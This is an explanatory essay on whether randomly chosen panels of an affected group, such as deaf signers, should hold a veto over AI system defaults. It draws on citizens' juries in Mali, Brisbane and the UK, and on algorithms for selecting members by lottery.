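# Randomly Selected Panels from an Affected Group as Holders of a Veto over AI Behavior

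## What is a randomly chosen panel with a veto over AI behavior?

A randomly chosen panel with a veto over AI behavior gives one group of people a binding say in how a widely used AI system acts. A lottery picks a few dozen members of the group most affected by some behavior of the system. They hear evidence about the behavior, discuss it over several days, and decide whether it may continue. If they decide against it, the company that runs the system must stop it. The panel is modeled on the trial jury. The main alternative, which is more familiar, is to ask the group's leaders.

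A developer trains one AI model, writes one set of defaults for it and ships both to everyone, so a single choice, such as which language the assistant answers in or how much it tells people about drug doses, reaches millions of people at once. "AI behavior" here means a default or rule that all the system's users share and the developer can change. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making a system follow a norm from the normative problem of deciding which norms it should follow. Either experts or the people affected could settle the normative problem. Steingrüber and Baum count sortition, choosing people for a public task by lottery, among the procedures that can make a decision by the affected people properly democratic.

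A default that suits most people can still hurt a few without the developer noticing. About 87,000 deaf people in the UK, roughly one resident in 800, use British Sign Language (BSL), according to *AI and British Sign Language* (2025) by RNID, a national charity for people who are deaf or have hearing loss. Suppose a developer judges a default by the share of users who are content with it. If every deaf signer went from content to furious, that share would fall by about an eighth of a percentage point, which looks like noise. Deaf signers would then be an affected group, meaning people whom a given AI behavior affects in a distinctive way.

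### A hypothetical hospital

In a hypothetical case, hospitals across a country use the same AI assistant to check patients in, answer their questions and take notes for doctors. After an update, a computer-generated signer appears by default on the bedside screen of any patient whose record shows that they sign, and interprets between the patient and staff. One patient lives near a small hospital that could never find an interpreter at night, and she can now follow what the doctor tells her. Another lives in a city where the hospital used to book a human interpreter for every appointment but has stopped because the screen is already there. The national association of deaf people believes that human interpreters should come first and the machine should sign only when no human can come, but nobody knows how many deaf people agree.

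The details are invented, but the pressures on both sides are real. RNID and another charity, SignHealth, surveyed 1,114 people in England who are deaf or have hearing loss. RNID's *Still ignored* (2025) found that 70% of them reported never being asked by the health service about their communication needs, although English rules require it to ask. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Deaf patients face ongoing barriers to accessible NHS information* (2025) highlights another finding from the same research, that nearly half of BSL users had not understood their diagnosis or treatment for lack of suitable communication. The charities recruited through their own networks, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but these are people a signing machine might help.

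There is also evidence of what others could lose. Caruso (2026), reporting for a New York local news channel, described deaf residents' complaints about medical visits where a remote interpreter on a video screen replaced one in the room. In *Video Remote Interpreting (VRI) in Healthcare Settings*, the US National Association of the Deaf asks providers to treat on-site interpreters as the main method and to use video only in urgent cases when no qualified interpreter can come. These objections concern human interpreters on a screen. Two international bodies, one of deaf people and one of sign language interpreters, also cautioned against replacing people with computer-generated signers, in a joint statement that the British Deaf Association reported in 2018.

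In August 2026 Google put a model on its phones that turns American Sign Language into English text, and Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) lists generating signing among the team's next aims. It also gives examples of the model's mistakes, including reading "prey" as "grey" in fast fingerspelling, a kind of error that would matter with the name of a drug. The headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*, implies that a hospital consultation is well outside the tool's intended use. A smaller company, ChatSign, already offers an on-screen signer that works in both directions and is talking to health care providers. Its founders told the press that they do not want to replace human interpreters and that their product costs less than hiring one (The National, *NYU Abu Dhabi translates speech into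 sign language using AI*, 2026).

Letting each patient switch the signer off may not be enough, because the default can affect more than the person using it. Once the machine signs by default, the hospital may stop booking interpreters, and a patient who switches it off then has no interpreter. The hospital makes that decision for all its deaf patients together, so no single patient controls it.

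### Veto, consultation, popular vote

A veto is the power to stop a behavior without the power to choose what replaces it. In the hospital case, the holder of a veto could switch off the signing default but could not order the hospital to hire interpreters or the developer to train a better signer. The developer could return with something else, perhaps a machine that signs only when the patient asks, and the holder could block that too or let it pass. The value of a veto therefore depends a lot on what people would use instead. Blocking the default may bring the interpreter back in the city, but at the small hospital at night it brings back written notes and guesswork.

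In a consultation, the developer asks for views and then decides for itself. Deaf organizations already have this kind of influence in some places. A committee of them advises Google on its sign language models and co-wrote an impact report on the phone release. In Britain, signers can register to learn about AI translation from experts, discuss it, and make recommendations to government and technology companies, according to RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026). Companies do not have to follow the recommendations.

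A vote of the whole population binds the developer but does little for a small group. If one voter in 800 is a deaf signer and all of them vote against the hospital default, the default still survives when 50.1% of everyone else votes for it. Most of those voters would never see the on-screen signer, and a slight preference for cheaper hospitals would be enough to carry the result. A group veto lets deaf signers block the default however everyone else votes. The main complaint against it is that the people who pay for the interpreters lose their vote.

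### Who could hold it

If a group is to have a veto, somebody has to exercise it. There are four candidates.

Leaders are people who hold recognized office in the group, by election, custom or appointment. An Indigenous nation with an elected council clearly has leaders. Deaf signers have no government, so their nearest equivalent is the officers of a national association.

An advocacy organization campaigns in the group's name, whether or not members of the group choose its officers. Advocates are often hard to distinguish from leaders. The British Deaf Association, for example, calls itself the UK's recognised representative body for BSL, and it also campaigns. Other organizations cover far more people than the affected group. More than 15 million adults in England are deaf or have hearing loss, according to *Still ignored*, and an estimated 73,000 of them are deaf BSL users. They are therefore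 about one in 200 of the people a general hearing-loss charity might speak for.

Such organizations do have knowledge, and staff who can answer at short notice. The British Deaf Association's discussion paper on AI signing (2025) shows how much they know. The association takes no side in principle for or against the technology. It lists gains, such as quick translation of official websites, and one deaf contributor's point that a machine might protect a patient's confidentiality in new ways. It also lists dangers that an outsider could easily miss. A system may flatten regional dialects and shut out older or deafblind signers, and it may be unable to interrupt and ask what somebody meant, as human interpreters do all the time. The association twice asks, "Who decides what is appropriate?" It wants deaf signers to be the primary decision-makers and developers to work closely with deaf-led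 organizations. In most cases the two demands would lead to the same decision, but when signers and their organization disagree about the hospital default, a developer has to choose between them.

The group could also hold a ballot of all its members. Everyone would count equally, and members would decide directly rather than through officers. But a ballot needs a list of voters, and each voter has little reason to spend days studying errors in interpreting for one vote among 87,000. The OECD contrasts adding up people's "top-of-mind opinions" with gathering a considered collective judgment.

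A mini-public is a body of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, deliberate and give a judgment. A panel is a mini-public whose members all come from the affected group.

### What a citizens' jury does

The closest working model is the citizens' jury, a small mini-public that questions witnesses over several days and gives a verdict or recommendations. Peter Dienel in Germany and Ned Crosby in the United States invented it within three months of each other in 1971. They did not learn of each other until 1985, according to *What is a Citizens' Jury?* by newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs such juries.

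A jury starts with a question, usually set by a public authority. newDemocracy finds that agreeing on a short, neutral wording takes longer than anything else in its dealings with governments. The authority also states in advance whether it will respond to the jury's answer, try it out, or carry it out. According to Participedia, an online reference work on public participation, the authority should then let an independent organizer run the process. The organizer sends invitations to random addresses. A second random draw, from the people who accept, picks jurors so that the jury matches the census on age, gender and any other traits that seem relevant. This is called stratified selection. Participedia gives the usual jury size as 12 to 25, while newDemocracy prefers 30 to 40.

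The jurors read background material and question witnesses, some of them neutral experts and some with a position to defend. In most juries the organizers pick the witnesses, but newDemocracy starts by asking the jurors what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them. After the hearings the jurors deliberate, which the OECD defines as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives in search of common ground. The OECD distinguishes deliberation from debate, where each side tries to win, and from bargaining, where people trade concessions. Finally the jurors reach a verdict by consensus or by vote, often with a threshold well above half, and they may attach a minority report. For example, two thirds of a 350-person South Australian jury on storing nuclear waste rejected the facility outright, and the remaining third wanted the discussion to continue. newDemocracy allows at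 least 40 hours in person, and Participedia warns that juries lasting a day or less tend to deliberate worse.

With few exceptions, citizens' juries advise. A public authority receives the report and then makes up its own mind.

### When every juror comes from one group

A jury made up only of deaf signers is hard to recruit, since no register of signers exists to draw from, and its members would know different things from ordinary jurors. An ordinary jury on hospital interpreting would need witnesses to explain what it is like to receive a diagnosis through a screen. A panel of signers would already know a good deal about this. It would need hearing witnesses for the rest, with engineers speaking on error rates, doctors on emergencies, and administrators on what interpreters cost. The panel would work in sign language, with interpreters for the hearing witnesses. RNID had to plan for something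 similar and sought a specialist interpretation partner when it launched its dialogue (*Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins*, 2026).

Drawing the panel from the affected group also gives every member a stake in the outcome, whereas part of the usual case for a lottery is that it finds people with no stake, in place of the interest groups that governments already hear from. Supporters argue that the people a behavior harms are best placed to judge whether the harm is tolerable. Steingrüber and Baum discuss the more general argument that people know better than experts what is good for them. They think its supporters need to defend it further, because people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The panel also has no outsiders to object when all its members share a mistake.

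The commissioning body may also be different. According to Česnulaitytė, an exercise counts as a representative deliberative process in the OECD's survey only if a public authority commissions it, participants are chosen by stratified random selection, and they deliberate face to face for at least a day. A panel that an AI company sets up to judge its own product could meet the last two conditions but not the first.

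### Four tests

Leaders, advocacy organizations, ballots and panels can each do well on some criteria and badly on others. Four criteria matter most, and all four matter more when the decision is binding.

Representativeness is how closely the holder's verdict matches the one the group's members would reach. If an advisory panel of 25 splits 14 to 11, the developer learns that deaf people are divided and can respond to that. If the panel has a binding veto, the same split removes the on-screen signer from every hospital, even though two jurors changing their minds would have kept it. A higher threshold makes one outcome harder to reach by a narrow margin, but it lets a minority impose the other. newDemocracy recommends 80%, which is 32 jurors out of 40. If blocking the default takes 32 votes, nine jurors who like it can keep it running, and if approving it takes 32, nine who dislike it can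 stop it for everyone.

The quality of deliberation depends on whether the people deciding hear sound evidence from several sides and weigh it. When a panel only advises, the developer's staff can catch a factual error before it does damage. When the panel has a veto, its errors can directly affect the result. For example, it might block a system because it believes the system stores video of patients, when the system sends only the positions of points on the body, as Google's model does. A review by researchers at McMaster University, which Participedia summarizes, found citizens' juries better at questions of value than at technical ones. The hospital case involves both the technical question of how often the machine misreads a sign and the value question of how many misreadings a patient should accept in return for an interpreter at three in the morning.

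Capture is control of a decision by an interested party, through money, pressure, framing or choice of evidence. Interested parties have little reason to spend much on influencing advice that a company can ignore. But control of a veto over a default in every hospital in the country would be worth a lot to the firm that makes the on-screen signer, to hospital managers who hope to save on interpreters, and to interpreters who depend on those bookings for income. The national association would also care about the result, though not for financial reasons.

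Legitimacy can mean that people should accept a body's right to decide, or that they do accept it, which is called perceived legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for giving affected people a say over AI is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion, but they add that its supporters must first show that an AI system's norms can coerce its users at all. A deaf patient whose hospital offers an AI interpreter or nothing comes fairly close to being coerced. But a veto also coerces people. The woman at the small hospital could lose the only interpreter she has ever had at night because strangers she did not elect and cannot vote out decided that deaf people were better off without it.

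## Have panels drawn from one group ever blocked a technology or a project?

One panel has blocked a technology, though it had no legal power to do so. In January 2006, a jury of 45 farmers in Mali rejected genetically modified crops, and the government then indefinitely postponed the law that would have allowed them. In Brisbane, Australia, a jury of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people can veto health research, but published accounts mention no project that it stopped for good. A British jury of patients and relatives in 2022 and three small panels of First Nations Australians in 2020 only gave advice.

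### The farmers' jury in Sikasso

When the jury met, almost four million people farmed cotton in Mali, and cotton brought in between half and three quarters of the country's export earnings. World prices were falling, and the state cotton company was losing money. A Malian research institute and USAID, the American aid agency, had proposed a five-year plan to develop and sell Bt cotton, which makes a bacterial toxin that kills some insect pests. Supporters expected farmers to spray less and harvest more. Farmers' groups wanted to know more first, partly because most Malians cook with cottonseed oil. In June 2005 the elected assembly of Sikasso, a cotton region in the south, called a workshop, which decided to hold a public debate. The assembly asked two researchers with long experience of such exercises to lead the debate.

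The same two researchers later wrote the main account of the jury. They openly sympathize with peasant movements and thought the jury was a success, so their account may be biased. However, they also list what went wrong, and they kept video recordings of the proceedings that others can check.

The organizers drew 269 farmers from all districts of the region by stratified lottery, then applied further criteria to cut them to 45. Pimbert (2007), in *A citizens' space for democratic deliberation on GMOs*, a note for a London institute that sat on the jury's steering committee, gives the starting number as 290 and adds that local organizations helped with the selection. The difference in pool size matters little. The cut to 45 matters more because it was not random, so anyone who wanted to tilt the jury could have done it at that stage. An oversight panel reviewed the cut and approved it.

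The 45 jurors worked in four commissions: seven large-scale farmers, 14 medium-scale farmers, 10 small-scale farmers, and 14 women from farms of every size. Each commission ran as a small jury with its own facilitator, and all four also met together. The organizers divided the jury this way because they feared that men and richer farmers would do most of the talking in a single group. About a fifth of the male jurors were indeed uncomfortable about sitting with women, and one said that women could not sensibly discuss GM science. By the last day he was praising how well the women had debated.

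Large-scale producers held seven of the jury's 45 seats, or about 16%, but according to the jury's verdict, which Pimbert reproduces, they make up only 2% of Mali's farmers. The jurors also thought that GM crops would be profitable only for large producers. If they were right on both counts, the farmers with the most to gain from the technology were over-represented on the jury, and they rejected it too.

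The jurors heard 14 witnesses over five days, including biotechnology scientists, a representative of the UN's food agency, and South African and Indian farmers who knew GM crops from their own districts. Each witness had roughly 50 minutes to speak, and jurors had about as long to ask questions. Witnesses stayed in hotels and jurors in a hostel at the hearing center, and the organizers barred contact between them outside the sessions. A South African grower recommended by Monsanto, the American seed company, told the small farmers that Bt seed cost three times as much as hybrid seed in his country. The commissions called back seven witnesses, and all four called back two Indian women who had filmed the ruin of cotton farmers in their district after insects destroyed the Bt crop.

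The jurors were good at spotting some false claims. When an official from Burkina Faso told them not to worry about pesticide poisoning because the body adapts to pesticides, they did not believe him. They were less careful with a Swiss experiment in which modified potato plants under temperature stress grew their tubers above the ground. They concluded that scientists cannot really predict how GM crops will behave, and they became more worried that oil from GM cotton might be unsafe, though one potato experiment is weak evidence about cotton oil.

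In the four months before the hearings, the jurors met in their own districts and, with the organizers' encouragement, widened the subject from GM cotton to GM crops and the future of farming in Mali. This let them consider debt, seed companies and the kind of village they wanted to live in. It also made the verdict harder to interpret, because a farmer who liked the cotton but feared foreign seed companies had one vote to cover both. Advice can be that broad, but a developer facing a veto would need to know which part of its product the panel objected to.

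The organizers added several checks on themselves. An oversight panel led by Ousmane Sy, a former government minister, attended the hearings and met the organizers every evening to criticize the day's work. Reporters came from Mali, France and Britain. Farmers, union officials, researchers and company representatives watched in silence and could take complaints to the oversight panel. The panel's independence was weakened because the two lead researchers, whose work it oversaw, sat on the executive committee that picked its members. Funding was another possible source of influence. Swiss and Dutch government aid agencies paid about nine tenths of the cost, and the organizers consider having more than one funder a further safeguard.

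### Who stayed away, and who tried to stop it

Four organizations that the jury most needed to hear from did not come, despite months of invitations from the regional assembly: Monsanto, USAID, the French cotton company DAGRIS, and the Syngenta Foundation, a non-profit with links to the seed and pesticide maker Syngenta. The foundation refused to let its chief scientist in Mali testify, and its director explained, "We are not going to participate in something we cannot control." Syngenta had appeared before a jury of small Indian farmers that rejected its GM rice in 2001, and the organizers think the bad publicity put the foundation off.

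The organizers concede that some arguments for GM farming may have reached the jurors in a weaker form as a result. They could not prevent this, since a jury of this kind has no power to summon anyone. Staying away must also have seemed low-risk because the verdict would only be advice, but it proved damaging. A binding veto would probably make companies more likely to attend, since a company that boycotted the hearing would risk losing its product by default.

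The other attempt to undermine the jury came from people who opposed GM crops. Two days before the opening, a group of activists and international peasant leaders decided that Syngenta controlled the event, although Syngenta's foundation was staying away because it had no control over it. The group asked witnesses from civil society to boycott the jury and planned to denounce it at the opening press conference. Members of La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, persuaded them to drop these plans a few hours before the jury began.

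The organizers later interviewed some of the people involved and found a second motive. Some peasant leaders feared that ordinary farmers would vote for GM cotton because they did not understand the issue. The farmers voted against it, as those leaders wanted. This is a small piece of direct evidence that a partly random panel of a group's members can reach the same answer as its leaders.

### What the verdict did

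All four commissions said no, for different reasons. The large farmers worried about fairness, because poorer neighbors could not afford the seed, and about quarrels between villagers if pollen from GM fields contaminated other fields. The medium and small farmers mostly wanted control over agricultural research. The women wanted to keep local seed varieties and get training in organic cotton and sesame. The agreement is more persuasive because the 45 members had such different interests, but the commissions were not independent of each other, since they had heard the same witnesses and met in the same plenaries.

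Much of the verdict goes beyond what a veto could do. The jurors asked for research on traditional varieties, for farmers to take part directly in research, and for training and support for organic farming. They also asked that scientists never work on GM crops in the name of Malian farmers.

The jurors handed their verdict to the regional assembly on 29 January 2006. In the following months, four of them defended it before more than 200 people in the capital, and members of the National Assembly questioned the agriculture minister in a three-hour debate. The government then indefinitely delayed the biosafety law that Mali needed before anyone could plant GM crops there.

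The organizers credit the jury with delaying the law, but they have an obvious interest in doing so. Better evidence comes from an official who wanted the law and had no reason to flatter the jury. In mid-2006, the environment ministry's biosafety coordinator complained to Peter Bryant, an outside assessor who was interviewing those involved, that things were stalling and that misinformation from the jury had made matters worse. Bryant was not fully independent, though, because he relied on the organizers' earlier work, with their permission.

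The claim that the jury drove Monsanto out of Mali is weaker. The company did concentrate its investment on neighboring Burkina Faso, but it had been running trials with researchers there since 2003, and Burkina Faso passed its own biosafety law in 2006. Monsanto's regional regulatory manager told a British newspaper that the company could not enter a country without clear rules. The jury helped keep Mali from adopting such rules, but Monsanto might have chosen Burkina Faso first anyway.

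The delay ended in December 2008, when a new government signed a biosafety law less than three years after the verdict. The organizers themselves say that a national coalition of peasant organizations held GM crops back after that, by campaigning in the countryside and keeping the government from issuing the rules needed to apply the law. The jury's success had encouraged the coalition, but the lasting block came from organizations with officers, members and time. The jurors had gone home in 2006, and a one-off panel cannot monitor what a government or a company does three years later.

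Burkina Faso's experience gives a rough idea of what Mali gave up. By 2010 about 80,000 farmers there had planted Bt cotton, an adoption rate of roughly 65%. In 2016 the government phased it out because the fibers were too short and the cotton sold badly, causing heavy losses. The organizers point out that several jurors had expected unintended changes in the plant to cause trouble. But the jurors were worried about GM crops in general and did not predict the fiber problem, and many Burkinabe farmers evidently thought the crop worth planting. Malian farmers avoided the losses but also gave up whatever some of them might have gained in the good years.

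An advisory verdict could have this much force partly because GM crops would stay illegal in Mali unless the government passed a law allowing them, so the government could respect the verdict by doing nothing. The draft law would also have required a national public consultation before even a field trial, and the jury had just shown how one might go. In the earlier hospital case, by contrast, the on-screen signer is already running in every ward, so it would stay in use if a panel of deaf signers advised against it and nobody acted.

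### A standing jury with a real veto

The panel with the clearest binding power is the Inala Community Jury, which first met in March 2011 in Inala, an outer suburb of Brisbane. The Queensland government runs a large Indigenous health service there. Many Indigenous Australians distrust health research, which has often ignored what communities wanted and at its worst served as a tool of colonial control. Because the service belongs to the government, its staff thought a local Indigenous body should decide whether research was in the community's interest. The jury's founders took the idea from citizens' juries but dropped the word "citizens" because citizenship came late to Indigenous Australians.

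*It puts a human face on the researched* (Bond, Foley and Askew, 2016) describes how the jury works. Four of the 14 members represent local Indigenous organizations. The service chose the other ten from people who answered a call for expressions of interest, looking for a mix of ages and sexes and for both Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander members. The service pays the members, who meet four times a year for four to seven hours. A researcher submits one page in plain language, explains the project in person and takes questions for about an hour. No research can go ahead at the service without the jury's approval, and the local ethics committee will not approve a project that the jury has not approved.

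According to Inala Indigenous Health Service's *Community Jury*, members say whether they support the research and, if not, what would have to change to make it acceptable. A researcher whose project is rejected therefore gets a list of problems to fix and can come back. The jury also approves results before publication, which amounts to a second veto.

Twelve researchers presented in the first year. By the time Bond and colleagues studied the jury, it had endorsed every project, though not always at the first attempt. One researcher rewrote her proposal after the jurors resisted it. At the next meeting she told them that their criticism had been hard to take but that she had learned from it, and a member who had been using her first name began to call her "Dr". By 2024 the jury had approved 75 projects.

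It is hard to find a project that the service blocked, and no final refusal appears in the evaluation or on the service's own pages. Descriptions of the rules disagree on whether a final refusal is possible. In one, projects without endorsement go back to the researchers for more work, while in another, a project that fails to meet the community's needs can in principle be rejected.

A veto may prevent bad projects even if nobody uses it. One doctor in the evaluation expected to keep the jury in mind in everything he planned, because having to face community members focused him on the community's interest more than anything else did. If most researchers think like him, they drop bad projects before the jury meets. According to Inala Indigenous Health Service's *COE Research & Education*, an internal research committee must also weigh each project's risks and benefits and approve it first,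 so the jury never sees the projects the committee rejects.

The less flattering explanation is that jurors find it difficult to refuse a polite professional who has come in person to ask. Bond and colleagues found that members paid more attention to the researchers than to their research. Members asked about a researcher's background and commitment to the community, and presentation style and personality seem to have influenced the decision. This is a reasonable way to judge whether someone will treat patients well over several years, but it would be a poor way to judge an AI default, because the engineer who presents it will not be at the bedside when the AI misreads a sign.

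The published evidence does not show which explanation is right. Bond and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and held one group discussion with 12 jurors. Two of the nine helped write the paper, and one of them also facilitates the jury. Bond and colleagues disclose this and took precautions, such as having an author with no role in running the jury lead the group discussion. But everyone they interviewed had presented a project, so the study would have missed any researcher who looked at the process and went elsewhere. A record of how many proposals changed, and how, would be much more informative than a count of approvals.

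Indigenous organizations can be blunter about refusing research. In *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community experiences and recommendations* (2025), a respondent from an Aboriginal-controlled city health service describes researchers who arrive with a finished design and want only a letter of support. The service declines most of these projects, without using a jury. This is one anonymous comment, and such late requests are probably worse than the average proposal to the Inala jury.

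In May 2026 the health district around Inala opened a second jury, which has 15 members and covers the whole district. Metro South Health's *Metro South launches Australian-first HHS Community Jury* (2026) explains that partner organizations sent some of the members, and that researchers must meet the jury in person every year while their projects run. The announcement mentions guidance and accountability but not a power to refuse projects.

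### Patients and embryo editing

In September 2022, 21 British people who had a genetic condition, or who cared for or were related to someone with one, spent four days deciding whether there were any circumstances in which a UK government should consider changing the law to allow the intentional editing of human embryos' DNA for serious genetic conditions. If Parliament ever allowed it, families like theirs would be the first, and perhaps the only, people offered it.

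Curato, Parry and van Dijk evaluated the jury in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*. They were outsiders who had no part in designing it, though they volunteered out of an interest in this kind of exercise. They watched the sessions, surveyed the jurors every day and interviewed speakers. They did not examine how the oversight group shaped the design or how the organizers wrote up the result.

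The organizers chose the jurors from volunteers rather than by lottery. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity that links patient groups, sent an open call to its networks, and about 100 eligible people applied. The organizers picked 24 to cover different conditions, regions, ages, ethnicities and levels of education, with more women than men because more women attend genetics clinics. Three of the 24 were too ill to come. All three were from minority backgrounds, which the organizers had deliberately over-recruited, so the jury that met was visibly whiter than the one selected. Any panel of people with serious illnesses faces the same problem, because the members most affected by a technology may be the least able to spend four days discussing it.

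Several jurors reasonably doubted that the question's wording was neutral, since anyone who can imagine a single circumstance in which a government should think about changing the law has to answer yes. All the jurors concluded that the government should consider debating a change, but when they placed their views on a scale from 0 to 10, the answers were spread out. Some wanted strict conditions first, and a minority thought the debate should not happen in present circumstances.

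Shorter accounts tend to leave out that last group. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity whose director the evaluators interviewed, reported a vote in favor of asking the government to consider changing the law. The organizers' announcement, Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens jury votes for government to begin serious discussion*, is closer to what the jurors agreed on. The jurors also wrote 15 recommendations, mostly about transparency, inclusion and equal access to treatment. These appear in Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), which all 21 jurors approved.

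The evaluators found that jurors mostly considered the process fair, and many liked not having to explain what a rare condition is like. But jurors disagreed about whose experience counted. One thought there were too many parents who carry a condition without having symptoms. Others thought people with visible or intellectual disabilities were missing. They could not check these impressions, because the organizers kept each juror's condition confidential. One juror, whose condition would count as serious under the proposed definition, asked whether that seriousness reduced the value of their life. People with serious conditions and healthy carriers planning a family both belong to the affected group, but they can want opposite things from the same law.

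Jurors from ethnic minorities also raised unequal access to health care, but the point got little attention in the table discussions. One woman felt silenced when she argued that equality should underlie every recommendation instead of having its own section. A facilitator brought this up at the staff meeting that evening, and two of the project's leaders raised it in front of everyone the next day. The jury eventually wrote equality into all the recommendations. So a minority within the group changed the result, but only after paid staff stepped in on its side. The argument might well have failed without them. A critic can say that the organizers steered the outcome, while the evaluators see the intervention as good facilitation.

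Serving was also hard on the jurors. Several cried, and anger peaked on the third day, when they had to discuss what makes a condition serious and some talked about relatives who had died. Two genetic counselors were present, though both also helped to lead the project. At Inala, too, a juror whose family had lived through petrol sniffing and youth suicide had to sit through a presentation on inhalant use. People from an affected group are asked to serve because of what they know, and drawing on that knowledge is sometimes painful for them.

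The jury's verdict was not binding. Wellcome Connecting Science, which runs public engagement on genetics, had commissioned the jury, so no regulator or minister had a duty to reply. One expert who spoke to the jury expected it to have very little direct effect for the time being.

The panels of First Nations Australians in 2020 had better access to policymakers. *No one ever comes back and asks us how could we do* (Crooks, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes three panels, with 22 members in all. The researchers recruited them through local networks to advise on keeping their communities safe from COVID-19. They met online for 16 hours over four weeks. Each time they heard evidence, they took home a booklet to discuss with their families, and then they deliberated for an hour without the researchers. All three panels ranked information and education as the most important measure. The researchers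 shared the results with policymakers, and national pandemic guidance included the main lessons.

### Lottery, one group, binding power

| Panel | Choice of members | Power | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers in Sikasso, Mali, 2006 (45) | Stratified lottery for a pool of 269, then selection by criteria | Advice to the regional assembly | Government delayed the biosafety law indefinitely; a new government signed one in December 2008 |
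| Inala Community Jury, Brisbane, since 2011 (14) | Four from local organizations, ten picked after an open call | Binding veto over research at the health service | Approved every first-year project, some after revision; 75 approvals by 2024; no known final refusal |
| UK jury on embryo editing, 2022 (21) | Organizers picked 24 from about 100 volunteers; 21 came | Advice, which no public authority had requested | 15 recommendations to share with policymakers |
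| First Nations COVID-19 panels, Australia, 2020 (22 across three panels) | Researchers recruited through local networks | Advice to health authorities | National pandemic guidance included the main lessons |

No case in the table combines a lottery, a single affected group and a binding veto. Sikasso comes closest to a lottery, but even there people made the final choice of panel members. Inala has a binding veto, but organizations or staff fill every seat. Criminal trial juries are randomly selected and have binding power, but their members come from the whole public.

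The Sikasso jury did not hold a veto, because the government could have ignored it at any time without breaking a rule. The government behaved as if the jury had one, and for a couple of years the effect was much the same. But the companies that stayed away evidently did not prepare for a binding decision. The case provides a lot of evidence on whether farmers can handle the subject, but little on how they would fare if their vote were final.

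A single obscure case would refute the claim that no such panel exists. The four exercises in the table are known largely because researchers ran them or wrote about them. A cooperative or a tribal government might have drawn lots for a committee with the power to refuse projects without ever appearing in a journal. It seems safe to say that nobody has published a careful study of such a panel, which leaves a developer who wants to know what would happen nearly as badly off as if none had existed.

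Inala could come close to such a panel by changing one step. The service already calls for volunteers and balances them by age and sex, so it could fill the ten open seats by drawing lots within those categories and leave the four seats for organizations as they are. It would lose some of the trust that comes from staff and neighbors knowing whom they have picked. Bond and colleagues credit much of the jury's success to relationships that the service had built over 20 years.

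## How can a panel be drawn by lot from a group that has no membership list?

Most affected groups have no complete membership list, and organizers can hold a proper lottery only among people they can reach. They can write to the whole population and ask members of the group to come forward, but this takes a huge number of invitations when the group is small. Otherwise they can use an incomplete list, ask organizations for names, let members recruit each other, or ask the users of an online service to identify themselves. Each of these methods leaves some people out. With any method, the lottery chooses only among volunteers.

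### The two-stage lottery

Most mini-publics, like citizens' juries, send random invitations and then draw a stratified sample from the people who accept. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined 282 mini-publics for the OECD and found this method in 59% of cases. The first mailing usually goes to at least 2,000 people in a small place and around 30,000 for a national exercise.

Climate Assembly UK, a 110-member mini-public that met in 2020, used this method. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that the assembly's letters went to 30,000 households and reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered. Older, urban and highly educated people were more likely to volunteer.

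Groups that are underrepresented among the volunteers would also be underrepresented on a panel chosen by a simple draw. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a 100-member panel in a country where 18% of people are not very concerned about climate change. If only 5% of the volunteers feel that way, a simple draw produces about five such panelists. Organizers therefore set quotas, which here might require between 16 and 20.

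### Choosing the panel from the pool

A computer program usually makes the second draw, because even a modest pool contains far too many possible panels to check by hand. A good program produces only panels that meet the quotas and keeps every volunteer's chance of a seat as close to equal as the quotas allow.

Suppose eight signers volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one younger and one older person, with one from a city and one from the country. One volunteer is young and from a city, three are young and from the country, three are older and from a city, and one is older and from the country. The young city-dweller can be paired only with the older country-dweller, and the other six volunteers can form nine pairs, so ten pairs meet the quotas. If the organizer picks one of the ten at random, the young city-dweller and the older country-dweller each have a 10% chance of a seat,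 and the other six volunteers each have a 30% chance. A program designed to equalize the chances picks the first pair 25% of the time and splits the remaining 75% evenly among the other nine pairs, which gives every volunteer a 25% chance.

Quotas often make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If a panel has one seat for a young person and one for an older person, and only two of the eight volunteers are young, each young volunteer has a 50% chance of a seat, while each of the six older volunteers has about a 17% chance.

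Older programs filled the seats one by one and accepted any panel that met the quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used one on the pools of ten real assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In the largest pool, with 1,727 people for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteers had at most 0.03%. The paper's own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool it raised the minimum to 2.6%. The volunteers with almost no chance under the older program had particular combinations of traits, so on a panel of signers it might almost never seat, for example, a young rural signer from an ethnic minority.

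LEXIMIN spreads its probability over fairly few panels, so one volunteer's chance of a seat can depend heavily on whether another gets one. In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being drawn, like the organizer who picked one of the ten pairs at random. Volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but the method is easy to explain and its results are hard to predict. It worked on 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried. For a panel of 45 signers, either program would probably be good enough, and the quality of the pool would matter much more.

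Quotas also need targets, which organizers normally take from a census. For a group without a register, organizers may not know how many members are over 65 or live in the country, so the targets are estimates.

### Dropouts

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panelists drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) found that across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without secure housing and those with the least education dropped out most. A panel can therefore meet its quotas when it is drawn but miss them by the first meeting. Similarly, the British jury on embryo editing lost three minority members to illness.

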